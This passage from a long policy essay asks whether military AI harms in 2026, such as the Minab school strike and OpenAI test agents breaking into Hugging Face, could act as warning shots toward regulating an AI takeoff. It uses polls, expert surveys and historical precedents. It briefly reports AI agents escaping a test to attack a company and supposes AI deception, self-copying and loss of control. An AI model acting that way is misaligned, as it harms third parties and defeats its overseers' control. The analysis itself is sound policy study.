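Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy. They argue that the film could work because its audience knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many older viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Past military harm helped these viewers imagine a larger catastrophe of the same kind. But a takeoff would not be a larger version of what happened at Minab, so reading about an out-of-date target list teaches people little about what an AI beyond human control would be like.

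Whether a military AI accident draws attention to a takeoff may depend more on whether it looks like a loss of control than on what it shows about the risk of one. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which military machines turn on humanity. A drone swarm that stopped responding to its operators would resemble the film even if the cause was a broken radio, while a strike in which everyone followed procedure and the software worked as intended would not.

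### How experts ranked the risks before Minab

Experts in AI risk were already worried about both weapons and more general dangers before the war with Iran. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

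The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as before, and once assuming that those bodies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
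|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

None of these categories matches loss of control exactly. The third row comes closest, but the first also covers abilities such as deception and self-copying, which an AI might use against its operators. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines autonomous weapons with malware and AI-designed germs, so readers can't tell from it how worried the experts were about targeting errors. The gap between the first two rows is too small to be meaningful.

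The experts also named the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so both answers were popular, but they were far from unanimous.

People who study these risks can evidently take weapons and more capable AI seriously at the same time. The study doesn't show whether a disaster would change the balance, though it could serve as a baseline if Saeri and colleagues repeated it. They would have to compare the estimates as well as the top-three lists, because a new worry can enter a list of three only if an old one drops out. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than others, and those on the panel estimated only the risks they said they knew about.

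### Polls around Minab and the Hugging Face break-in

The strike on the school in February 2026 and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July could have provided a direct test. But no published poll appears to have asked the same question about extinction or loss of control shortly before and after either event. There also seems to be no count of news stories that would show whether coverage of a takeoff rose or fell.

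Existing polls suggest that military AI has received little attention. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reported in September that only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov. In a Politico poll from the same month, more than 60% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would kill everyone. So most of those who feared extinction can't have got the idea from closely following AI's use in the war.

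Worry about AI was growing before the strike, so simply comparing polls from before and after it would be misleading. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and a later YouGov poll found that this concern had risen since March 2025. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The second Quinnipiac poll came out a month after Minab, but a strike on a school in Iran is unlikely to have made Americans fear for their jobs. Two weeks before the strike, 58% already told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI little or not at all.

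Differences in question wording also make polls hard to compare. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June considered it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Politico found that more than 60% of Americans considered this at least moderately likely. Some of the difference may be a real rise, but the two results can't show how much, because "at least moderately likely" is an easier answer to give than "likely" and Politico's poll wasn't limited to registered voters.

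In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. The heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown at the time, which could have raised concern even without the war or the break-in.

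Concern about human control of AI was widespread seven months after the Minab strike, so the strike had not crowded it out altogether. This is only weak evidence against crowding out, because a harm that few people connect with AI is unlikely to displace other concerns about AI.

### A study that would fill the gap

An experiment could separate the effect of AI involvement from the effect of the deaths. Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. The first would read nothing. The second would read about a strike on a school caused by an outdated record, with no mention of software. The third would read the same report, except that it would also say an AI system had put the school on the target list. The fourth would read about AI agents that broke out of a test and attacked a company.

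Everyone would then rate their concern about faulty targeting and about a hard takeoff, and divide 100 points among these two problems and several unrelated to AI. The difference between the second and third groups would show what the AI's involvement added. The fourth group would show whether an event that looks more like a loss of control has a larger effect.

The ratings and the points could move in opposite directions. Suppose the third group rates its concern about a takeoff at 5.4 out of 10, compared with 5.0 in the second group, but gives the takeoff 15 points instead of 20. The story would have made people more worried about a takeoff but less willing to put resources into it. Researchers should use both measures, because the ratings alone would show only spillover and the points alone would show only crowding out. They should also ask again a month later, in case the effect fades.

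To study a real disaster, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions every month, starting before it happens. Ordinary polls are too noisy to detect small changes. With two separate polls of 1,000 people each, a change from 46% to 49% is within the margin of error for the difference, about four percentage points. Researchers could also count news stories every week. If the number of stories about military AI rose after a disaster, researchers could check how many mentioned a loss of control, and whether stories about a takeoff became rarer than the earlier trend would predict.

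### The public, legislators and funders

Even a good study of public opinion would not settle the matter, because the people who write laws and fund research face different limits. People can worry about many things at once, but they rarely make AI a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. About 2% of voters thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high, while a quarter thought extinction likely but did not. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. A disaster could therefore greatly increase fear of a takeoff without putting much pressure on politicians. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public doesn't treat an issue as important.

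Legislators have limited time, but some agendas can expand more easily than others. In October 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. An order like this can be lengthened to cover more subjects. The AI Safety Summit in Britain the following month had room for only four roundtables on risks, three of which covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. After a military disaster, the same limit could draw attention away from a takeoff if the next summit had to make room for targeting errors.

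Different bodies also tend to be responsible for the two problems. A defence committee can investigate a strike while a technology committee questions AI companies, so neither has to drop its subject. One problem is more likely to crowd out the other when a single committee or minister handles all AI issues.

Funders have to choose more openly, since a dollar spent on one problem can't be spent on another, but funding for work on present harms continued in 2023. In August the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its previous grant to the group, made in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these figures rule out only a quick collapse in funding.

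All these examples concern how growing talk of extinction affected attention to present harms. Even in that direction, the evidence about institutions is unsettled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but treats as open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

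Expertise may be the scarcest of these resources after a military disaster. A government can find extra money for AI safety within a year, but it takes longer to train people who understand how advanced AI systems fail. If the government moved its few experts to the inquiry into the strike, work on a takeoff could slow even while the public, the legislature and the funders were paying more attention to it.

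## Whether early disasters lead to effective regulation

Even if a military disaster made people worry about a takeoff, legislators would still need a rule that addressed that risk, the votes to pass it, and enough time for it to take effect. Some disasters have led to binding rules within months, while others have led to almost none.

### Policy windows and focusing events

In the 1980s the American political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments act on a problem when they do. He described three streams that run mostly separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as one the government should fix. In the policy stream, officials, researchers and campaigners develop solutions, often long before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. *Public health policy and walking in England*,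 which applies his framework to a health campaign, defines a "policy window" as the point where the three streams meet and major change becomes possible.

A disaster mainly affects the problem stream. If a swarm of drones ignored its operators and attacked a town, the problem would be hard to deny. But the policy window could still close without new regulation if no one had drafted a workable limit on AI research, or if the government was counting on AI companies to help it win the war.

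Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for an event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, thought this definition was too broad (Birkland 2018). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Harm from military AI does not easily meet the last condition. The world learned of the deaths at Minab within days, but AI's part in them emerged over months and is still disputed.

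Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. After Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, a claim that would keep the issue away from its software.

Attention can also fade. According to *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa, focusing events, such as disasters, have only brief effects unless there is also firmer evidence of a problem. Governments usually look for that evidence in figures such as deaths, costs or disease rates. Armies publish no comparable figures for AI targeting, so after a bad strike the public can't tell whether it was an exception.

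### Regulation and mere reaction

Effective regulation means binding, enforced rules that cover the danger in question and take effect before it arrives. A government can react strongly to a disaster without making such rules, for example by opening an inquiry or issuing a voluntary code.

Even a binding, enforced rule can protect against one danger but not another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American regulators overhauled operator training and emergency planning. This made American reactors safer but could not fix the design of Soviet ones.

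### Two weapons, two bans

Governments banned landmines only after the mines had harmed many people. By the early 1990s, mines were killing or maiming thousands of civilians a year, many of them long after the wars had ended. A 1980 treaty limited the use of mines but had little effect. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. When talks that included the main military powers produced only modest new limits, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban on mines designed to be set off by people. They signed the treaty in December 1997, fourteen months after the invitation and more than five years after the campaign began, and it took effect in March 1999.

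Over the treaty's first fifteen years, the number of recorded casualties fell by more than half. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, because they feared a Russian attack. A rule that governments abandon when they feel threatened may not hold in a race for powerful AI, when they would feel threatened most of the time.

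By contrast, governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC began holding expert meetings in 1989. In October 1995 a United Nations conference adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. China was offering such a weapon for sale that year. The same conference failed to agree on tighter limits for landmines, which had injured vastly more people, so the amount of harm can't have decided the outcome.

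The ban on blinding laser weapons is the best precedent for a rule adopted before a disaster, but governments gave up little by accepting it. Their armies kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even though these can also damage eyes, and few commanders thought they needed to blind enemy soldiers to win. A limit on AI research would require governments and companies to give up something they value far more.

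### Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19

The best-known fast response followed the Chernobyl disaster. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months of the explosion, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance.

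Several conditions made this possible. The fallout had crossed borders and harmed many countries, and its source was beyond dispute. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union was becoming more willing to discuss its failures. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, included countries from both Cold War blocs, and employed both reactor experts and people who could draft treaties. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating but produced only a non-binding plan.

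The five months it took to adopt the two conventions after Chernobyl are misleading, because the conventions covered what countries owe one another after an accident and didn't require anyone to make reactors safer. A binding treaty on reactor safety was not adopted until 1994 and took effect in 1996, ten years after the explosion. Governments might similarly respond to an AI disaster within months by requiring AI companies to report accidents, but that rule wouldn't make a takeoff any less likely.

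Smaller accidents can still lead to institutions that serve as models after larger ones. Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, American power companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. The accident led to no treaty, because the harm stayed within one country, but after Chernobyl, nuclear operators modeled a worldwide association on the institute.

The treaty on the ozone layer also depended on earlier work. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light, and the chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then the United Nations Environment Programme had spent years on negotiations, and the largest American manufacturer had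 come to support a ban because it expected to sell the substitutes. The protocol was binding, covered the right danger and restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so it meets the definition of effective regulation better than the Chernobyl conventions do. But ozone loss is a slow danger that takes much longer than six weeks to develop.

COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl and led to much weaker rules. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website for If Anyone Builds It, use the pandemic as their main example of a wasted warning. Their concern is gain-of-function research, which they describe as making viruses deadlier or more infectious in the laboratory. Biosecurity experts had warned for years that such a virus might escape, and scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance of a leak should have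 been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, especially as few researchers do them. In August 2025 the research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

Uncertainty about the cause is only part of the explanation. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes the pandemic as a massive focusing event accompanied by political polarisation and a flood of information and misinformation. People who couldn't agree on what had happened were unlikely to agree on a remedy. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks, but it concentrates on preparing for outbreaks and sharing medical supplies. The United States stayed out, and no authority can enforce the agreement directly.

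### Beyond the famous cases

Famous cases can mislead, because people remember the disasters that changed something. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries to see whether those that had suffered more floods, storms and other natural hazards than usual between 2007 and 2011 then made more progress in reducing the risk. They measured progress using governments' ratings of themselves, from 1 to 5, on 22 kinds of activity, such as early warning and education.

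Most of the countries reported some progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters generally didn't improve more than the rest. If anything, they improved slightly less. The result held whether Nohrstedt and colleagues measured severity by deaths, people affected or economic losses. The study is evidence against the idea that more harm reliably brings better policy, though governments may exaggerate their own progress, and a few years may be too short for a large reform. It is weaker evidence about accidents with a human cause, because a flood has no manufacturer for voters to blame.

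It also found large differences between countries with similar disasters. Chile improved a great deal and Japan barely at all, though both had suffered far more deaths than usual for them. Japan may have had less room to improve. Something other than the size of the disaster must explain such differences.

A 2026 review of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19 suggests what it might be, at least for international agreements. In these cases, agreement was more likely when

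- a trusted institution with technical experts already existed,
- the cause was clear,
- the harm crossed borders,
- the main governments' interests pointed the same way, and
- a workable solution was ready.

These conditions are only a rough guide, because they overlap and are drawn from four well-known cases. Even so, Minab fits them poorly. The victims lived in one country, the government responsible was at war with that country, people dispute whether AI was a cause, and no international body can inspect military AI. A runaway drone swarm that killed people in several countries would fit them better, though there would still be no international body able to inspect military AI.

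### Eight criteria for a useful warning

Those conditions concern agreements on any subject. In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that would lead to action against superintelligence in particular:

1. It is likely to happen.
2. It happens early enough for people to prevent the larger danger.
3. It is visceral, so people notice it and remember it.
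4. It is sudden, so people experience it as a single moment.
5. It is unexpected enough to make people reconsider their beliefs.
6. People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
7. It causes a backlash against AI development, not enthusiasm for more.
8. A well-designed response is available and has well-placed advocates.

They applied the first seven criteria to several possible events, including three military ones. The first is the use of AI in command and control, in systems such as Maven that help officers direct a war. The second is armed robots that fight or police people. The third is a leap in drone software, with an advanced AI writing much better code for drones that armies already own. They left out the eighth criterion because it depends more on advocates than on the event. The verdicts below cover all eight criteria and rest partly on their reasoning and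 partly on the record of military AI so far.

| Criterion | Command and control | Armed robots | Drone software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Already in use | Partly in use | Plausible |
| Early enough | Yes | Probably | Possibly not |
| Visceral | Mostly hidden | Yes | To specialists |
| Sudden | No | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Unexpected | Doubtful | Doubtful | If the leap is large |
| Attributed to AI | Disputed | Perhaps to the machine's maker | Perhaps only by insiders |
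| Backlash | Unlikely | Weak | Unlikely |
| Response ready | For targeting errors | For autonomous weapons | Very little |

The first two criteria are the easiest to meet. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use Maven. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of 2026. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. The leap in drone software is still hypothetical. AI will probably surpass people at writing code before it surpasses them at designing hardware, so better software could arrive first. But an AI able to write that software might also be able to speed up AI research, in which case the warning would come when a takeoff was already close.

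Armed robots meet the third criterion by far the best. Film of a machine hunting a person would disturb almost anyone, whereas Maven is used on classified screens. A drone that defeated ten older drones in a dogfight would mainly alarm defence officials, though their reaction may matter most.

Harm from robots would be harder to attribute to AI. The public could blame the manufacturer or the police force that bought the robot, and never think of the AI companies whose models helped design it. If a drone caused harm, people might not connect it to AI unless someone revealed that an AI had written its code. For command and control, Minab has already shown how long an argument over attribution can last.

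After a military AI disaster, a government in a hurry could pursue limits on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed at the United Nations since 2014, or better human review of targets, which people have often called for. Neither measure would restrict what a company does with AI on its own computers.

### Habituation and the demand for more military AI

The researchers are most pessimistic about military AI on the remaining factors of suddenness, surprise and backlash. Armies adopt it in steps, and each step looks like a small addition to the last. Image recognition made American targeting about ten times faster, and language models later made it another five times faster. A fiftyfold jump in one day might have caused alarm, but the two increases came years apart, and people got used to the first before the second arrived.

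The same has happened with robots. Tear gas dropped from drones caused regional outrage in 2018 and again in 2024 but no lasting response, and the press mostly covers robot assaults in Ukraine as defence industry news. Research on climate change suggests why gradual change fails to alarm people. Rachit Dubey and other psychologists found that people thought climate change had a greater impact when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a graph of gradually rising temperatures. To cause alarm, a military event would have to be as clear a change as a lake failing to freeze. The first time armed robots fired on protesters in a wealthy democracy might be such an event.

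Even a shocking event may increase demand for military AI. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting its casualties by up to 30%, and parents of soldiers elsewhere may well want their own army to use robots too. Generals who see a rival's AI win a battle are most likely to respond by asking for better AI.

This argument is good for displays of power, and all three military examples are mainly displays of power. It is weaker for accidents. If an army's own drones killed several hundred of its soldiers, saving soldiers' lives would become a reason to oppose robots rather than to use them. It is less certain that the anger would extend to AI research, since the army could satisfy most of its critics by grounding the drones until their makers had fixed them.

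### Whether there would be someone to blame

The case for expecting strong rules relies on a difference between COVID-19 and a nuclear accident. lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied to people who thought that governments would ignore an AI disaster as they had ignored the lessons of the pandemic. A pandemic looks like a natural event, so there are only dull institutional failures to blame. Three Mile Island didn't conclusively kill anybody, but it had a visible culprit, and in lc's view the resulting regulation made new American reactors uneconomic. (Orders for new reactors had in fact begun to collapse several years earlier because of rising costs, so the accident can't take all the credit.)

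lc expects that if the media could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, politicians would compete to condemn it and AI research would nearly shut down. The response might resemble the American reaction to the September 11 attacks, which included a war in the wrong country but also a new government department and much larger budgets for intelligence agencies. lc doesn't claim that the response would be wise, but thinks even a clumsy one would place heavy burdens on anyone who wanted to build something similar.

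Commenters on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* raised objections. One agreed that a large disaster would bring strong rules, but thought that small disasters from weaker AI were more likely and would not bring them. Another pointed out that nuclear regulation fell on power stations and largely spared the military. The same division after an AI disaster might stop the public from buying powerful chips while the leading laboratories carried on. A third imagined a nuclear explosion that some experts blame on an AI, others on hackers and others on thieves. In this scenario, the evidence points to AI only after a year, when the explosion is no longer news.

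The second objection matters most here. A government can punish a civilian company for a disaster without punishing itself, but when its army causes one, the government is partly to blame, holds much of the evidence, and may still need the weapon. lc's argument therefore applies much better to a laboratory accident than to a military one. The argument would be somewhat stronger for a military disaster if investigators traced it to a fault in a commercial model.

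### Whether leaders need a disaster at all

David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, argued in August 2026 that people compare AI with the wrong cases. Politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting, with little risk to themselves, because the danger was mainly to other people. A superintelligence beyond human control would threaten politicians too. Krueger expects that if they understood this, they would treat it like a possible war with a rival power and would not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

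In support, he says that he has seen more and more people come to share his concern over more than fifteen years, and that the change has been very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks most people are inattentive or misinformed, not indifferent, so an open letter or a harmless but alarming incident could be enough. Job losses could also create the political will to stop AI development, and he notes that the public regularly gets worked up about things that matter much less.

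Krueger's best precedent is the atomic bomb. Governments grasped how destructive it would be before anyone had set one off, and they responded by building it. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they failed to agree on how to do it and built thousands of warheads. It took a near-disaster to bring them to an agreement, and the first treaty to limit nuclear tests came in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. So leaders who fear for their own lives may act early, as Krueger expects, but their first act may be to try to get ahead of their rivals.

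One reader replied to Krueger that most people's beliefs are emotional and that they rarely learn from abstract predictions. The reader added that a vivid film or a realistic scenario might be enough, without a real disaster. Despite their apparent disagreement, both think the obstacle is that people don't yet feel the danger.

*Preparing for a warning shot* takes a position between these views. Governments are bad at acting on risks that nobody has seen, so they need less foresight after a visible failure. Pauses in AI development and compulsory oversight might become open to discussion only after such a failure. That discussion may or may not go well, which the post treats as a reason to prepare for it.

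### Prepared support

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks many of her allies are wrong to count on a disaster to bring about regulation. In her view, a disaster works as a warning only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly, and see what to do next.

She imagines an AI that controls life-support machines and kills several thousand patients because it has decided that this minimises cost and suffering. At first, one hospital would report a power cut, another would blame a faulty software update, and newspapers would run articles about the poor state of medical technology. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation, and some would be arguing about whether doctors should have kept those patients alive. After a drone attack in a war zone, people would have even more explanations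 to choose from, including enemy jamming and enemy lies.

A reader commenting on her essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, quotes a related objection by the writer Gwern, that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot stops short of the worst outcome, so someone who already fears AI sees a narrow escape, while someone who doesn't sees a minor fault that engineers can easily fix.

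Elmore's own experience is an example. When ChatGPT appeared, many people saw it hold a conversation and merely thought it was clever. Elmore had already thought for years about whether machines could learn to use language and what would follow if they did. Seeing ChatGPT converse changed her view of how soon AI would surpass people, and within months she had left her job to campaign.

This answers lc in part. Anti-nuclear activists had spent years warning of a meltdown before Three Mile Island, so the accident confirmed a warning the public had already heard. Without the activists, it might have been treated as a technical problem with a valve. But lc's example suggests that such warnings can be fairly crude. The activists didn't have to teach the public how a reactor works. Similarly, people who had heard only that AI might escape control would roughly understand the significance of a drone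 swarm that had done so.

### When fear makes things worse

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk from superintelligence, doubts that a frightened public would help. In 2022 he argued that good AI policy requires people to get many things right at once, and that a disaster changes only one of them, how afraid people are. People who misunderstood the danger before a disaster would still misunderstand it afterwards, and the rules they wrote in a panic might last for decades.

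He listed several ways this could backfire. Countries with the most cautious researchers might adopt the strictest rules, letting reckless researchers elsewhere catch up. AI researchers who resented the rules might turn against safety work altogether. A disaster could also convince governments that AI is enormously powerful, leading them to invest more in it or take over its development. He also worried that the warning might come too late to matter.

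Bensinger also guessed, very roughly, at the effects of a disaster in 2023, assuming that human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 2050. He gave an 85% chance that it would make no major difference to humanity's prospects, a 12% chance that it would make them a lot worse and a 3% chance that it would make them a lot better. Another forum user considered a more extreme disaster, a graphic one in or near the developed world that kills at least a million people and is clearly the fault of AI, and gave a better than even chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a year. Both guesses could be right, since work could stop for a year and then resume under worse rules.

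lc accepted much of this, and didn't expect governments to handle so hard a problem reasonably even if they tried. The two differ on what a bad response is worth. For lc, rules that make AI research slow and expensive buy time even if their authors misunderstand the danger, while Bensinger thinks they may buy very little and do lasting damage. Part of the answer depends on hardware. Bensinger argued that software is hard to regulate and that a powerful AI may eventually run on a cheap laptop. A reader of lc's post replied that if such AI needs specialised chips that only very large companies can afford, regulation could be surprisingly effective, as it has been with reactors. In late 2026 the most capable AI still requires enormous data centres to train, which favours lc for now.

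Competition between governments could make a frightened reaction worse in a more predictable way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything and a disaster hurts both sides, whoever causes it. A simplified version shows how the result arises. If a side builds the AI first, it gains V when its AI turns out to be safe, which has probability p, and otherwise loses D. If it lets its rival go first, it gains nothing when the rival's AI is safe, which has probability q, and otherwise also loses D. The advantage of going first is then

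(p × V) + (p − q) × D

With invented values of 100 for V and 90% for p, the advantage of going first is 90 if the rival's AI is just as likely to be safe, because the second term is zero however large D is. A warning shot that made everyone more afraid of a disaster would not change that advantage. But if each side trusts its own engineers more and puts the rival's chance of building safe AI at 70%, a warning shot that raises D from 100 to 500 raises the advantage from 110 to 190, so the added fear makes both sides race harder.

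In the simplified model, each side can only go first or let its rival do so. Suppose both could instead sign an enforced agreement that stops them and gives each zero. When D is 500, going first is worth 40 on average, so each side would still rather go first than sign. If a worse shock raises D to 1,000, going first is worth minus 10, and both would do better to sign. The same fear that speeds up a race can therefore make governments willing to end it, if they believe the other side will comply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise makes an exception for a warning severe enough to bring in outside liability or other measures that change what each side stands to gain or lose.

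Bensinger's objections are strongest against rules that people invent after the disaster. A treaty that experts had drafted and criticised for years beforehand would be less likely to reflect panic, and if it included the main rivals, it would not restrain only the cautious countries. Campaigners can't write every rule in advance, since nobody knows what form the disaster will take, but they can prepare ways to investigate it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. They want governments to begin with rules that make it easier to identify and study the risks of AI. If such rules covered military systems and required armies to keep records that outside investigators could read, it might take weeks instead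 of years to settle whether AI had caused a disaster. Armies would resist this requirement, which is easier to impose before a war than during one.

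## What governments and companies did after the harms of 2026

Two events in 2026 allow a rough comparison of how people respond to a military harm and to an alarming event at an AI company. On 28 February, American missiles hit the school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face. The break-in killed nobody, but it looked much more like a loss of control than the strike did.

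For each response, it helps to know whether anyone can enforce it, whether it addresses military AI or a possible takeoff, and whether the event caused it. Causes are easy to get wrong because a response can come close in time to an unrelated event. For example, Illinois's governor signed an AI law called SB 315 on 6 July. The break-in happened the same month, but the agents didn't attack until 11 July.

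### Questions in Congress

Within two weeks of the strike, 46 Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon, and on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats did the same. The House members asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. According to Military Times, they were still waiting for an official explanation later that month. The strike plainly led to these letters, but the Pentagon didn't have to reply to them. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so they couldn't issue subpoenas on their own.

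Some lawmakers weren't sure AI had played any part in the war. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, a report by Iran's Mehr News Agency, says one senator has no reason to believe AI was involved in the targeting but needs to "know that for a fact".

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That could be true of Minab, where people reviewed the target, but it did not answer the House members' question of whether anyone had checked the target properly. Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that American law holds commanders responsible for strikes but puts no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but leaves open what is appropriate.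 Hegseth was therefore restating a three-year-old policy. Vice President J.D. Vance later took the same position at the Air Force Academy's graduation ceremony, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body with one chairman from each party and no power to write or amend bills, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make. The Minab strike may have prompted the hearing, but the commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which first appeared in June, discusses AI in war generally and doesn't mention Minab or Iran.

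A week later, almost seven months after the strike, Democrats wrote to defence officials again, still asking for an investigation. According to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026), they feared that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations.

The annual defence bill is the obvious place for a binding rule, since Congress passes one nearly every year. The law for 2026, which President Trump signed ten weeks before Minab, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, including systems as capable as people. This requirement is closer to the subject of a takeoff than anything Congress did about Minab, but it can't have been a response to either event. In the draft for 2027, the Senate committee asks the Army how it plans to deploy small drones on a larger scale, because the committee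 finds the current approach "fragmented and insufficient", Defense Daily reports. The request concerns getting drones to soldiers and doesn't address how software picks targets. The draft also won't be binding unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

### What the Pentagon changed

The clearest effects of the strike were Central Command's tighter target reviews and the upgrades to Maven. Officers have to follow the new procedures, but their superiors can withdraw the procedures at any time, and no court or outside inspector enforces them. The procedures address the kind of mistake that killed the children in Minab and are unrelated to a takeoff.

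Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its use of AI. In March, while Congress was waiting for answers, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. In the memo, he also pushed every military branch to adopt Maven by September. Military Times reports that in February, Hegseth had cut about 90% of the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studies how to avoid killing civilians.

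Hegseth also told the House Armed Services Committee that the military would soon have a command dedicated to autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. The Pentagon set up the command in October. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the department was sprinting "as fast as we can with scissors".

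The expansion shows that the Minab strike did not persuade the Pentagon to slow down. The strike probably didn't cause the expansion, which fits a policy that Hegseth was already pursuing. The war may have strengthened his case, since commanders valued the speed. Retired general Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command before the war, said his staff had built a system able to handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was improving it daily.

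### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

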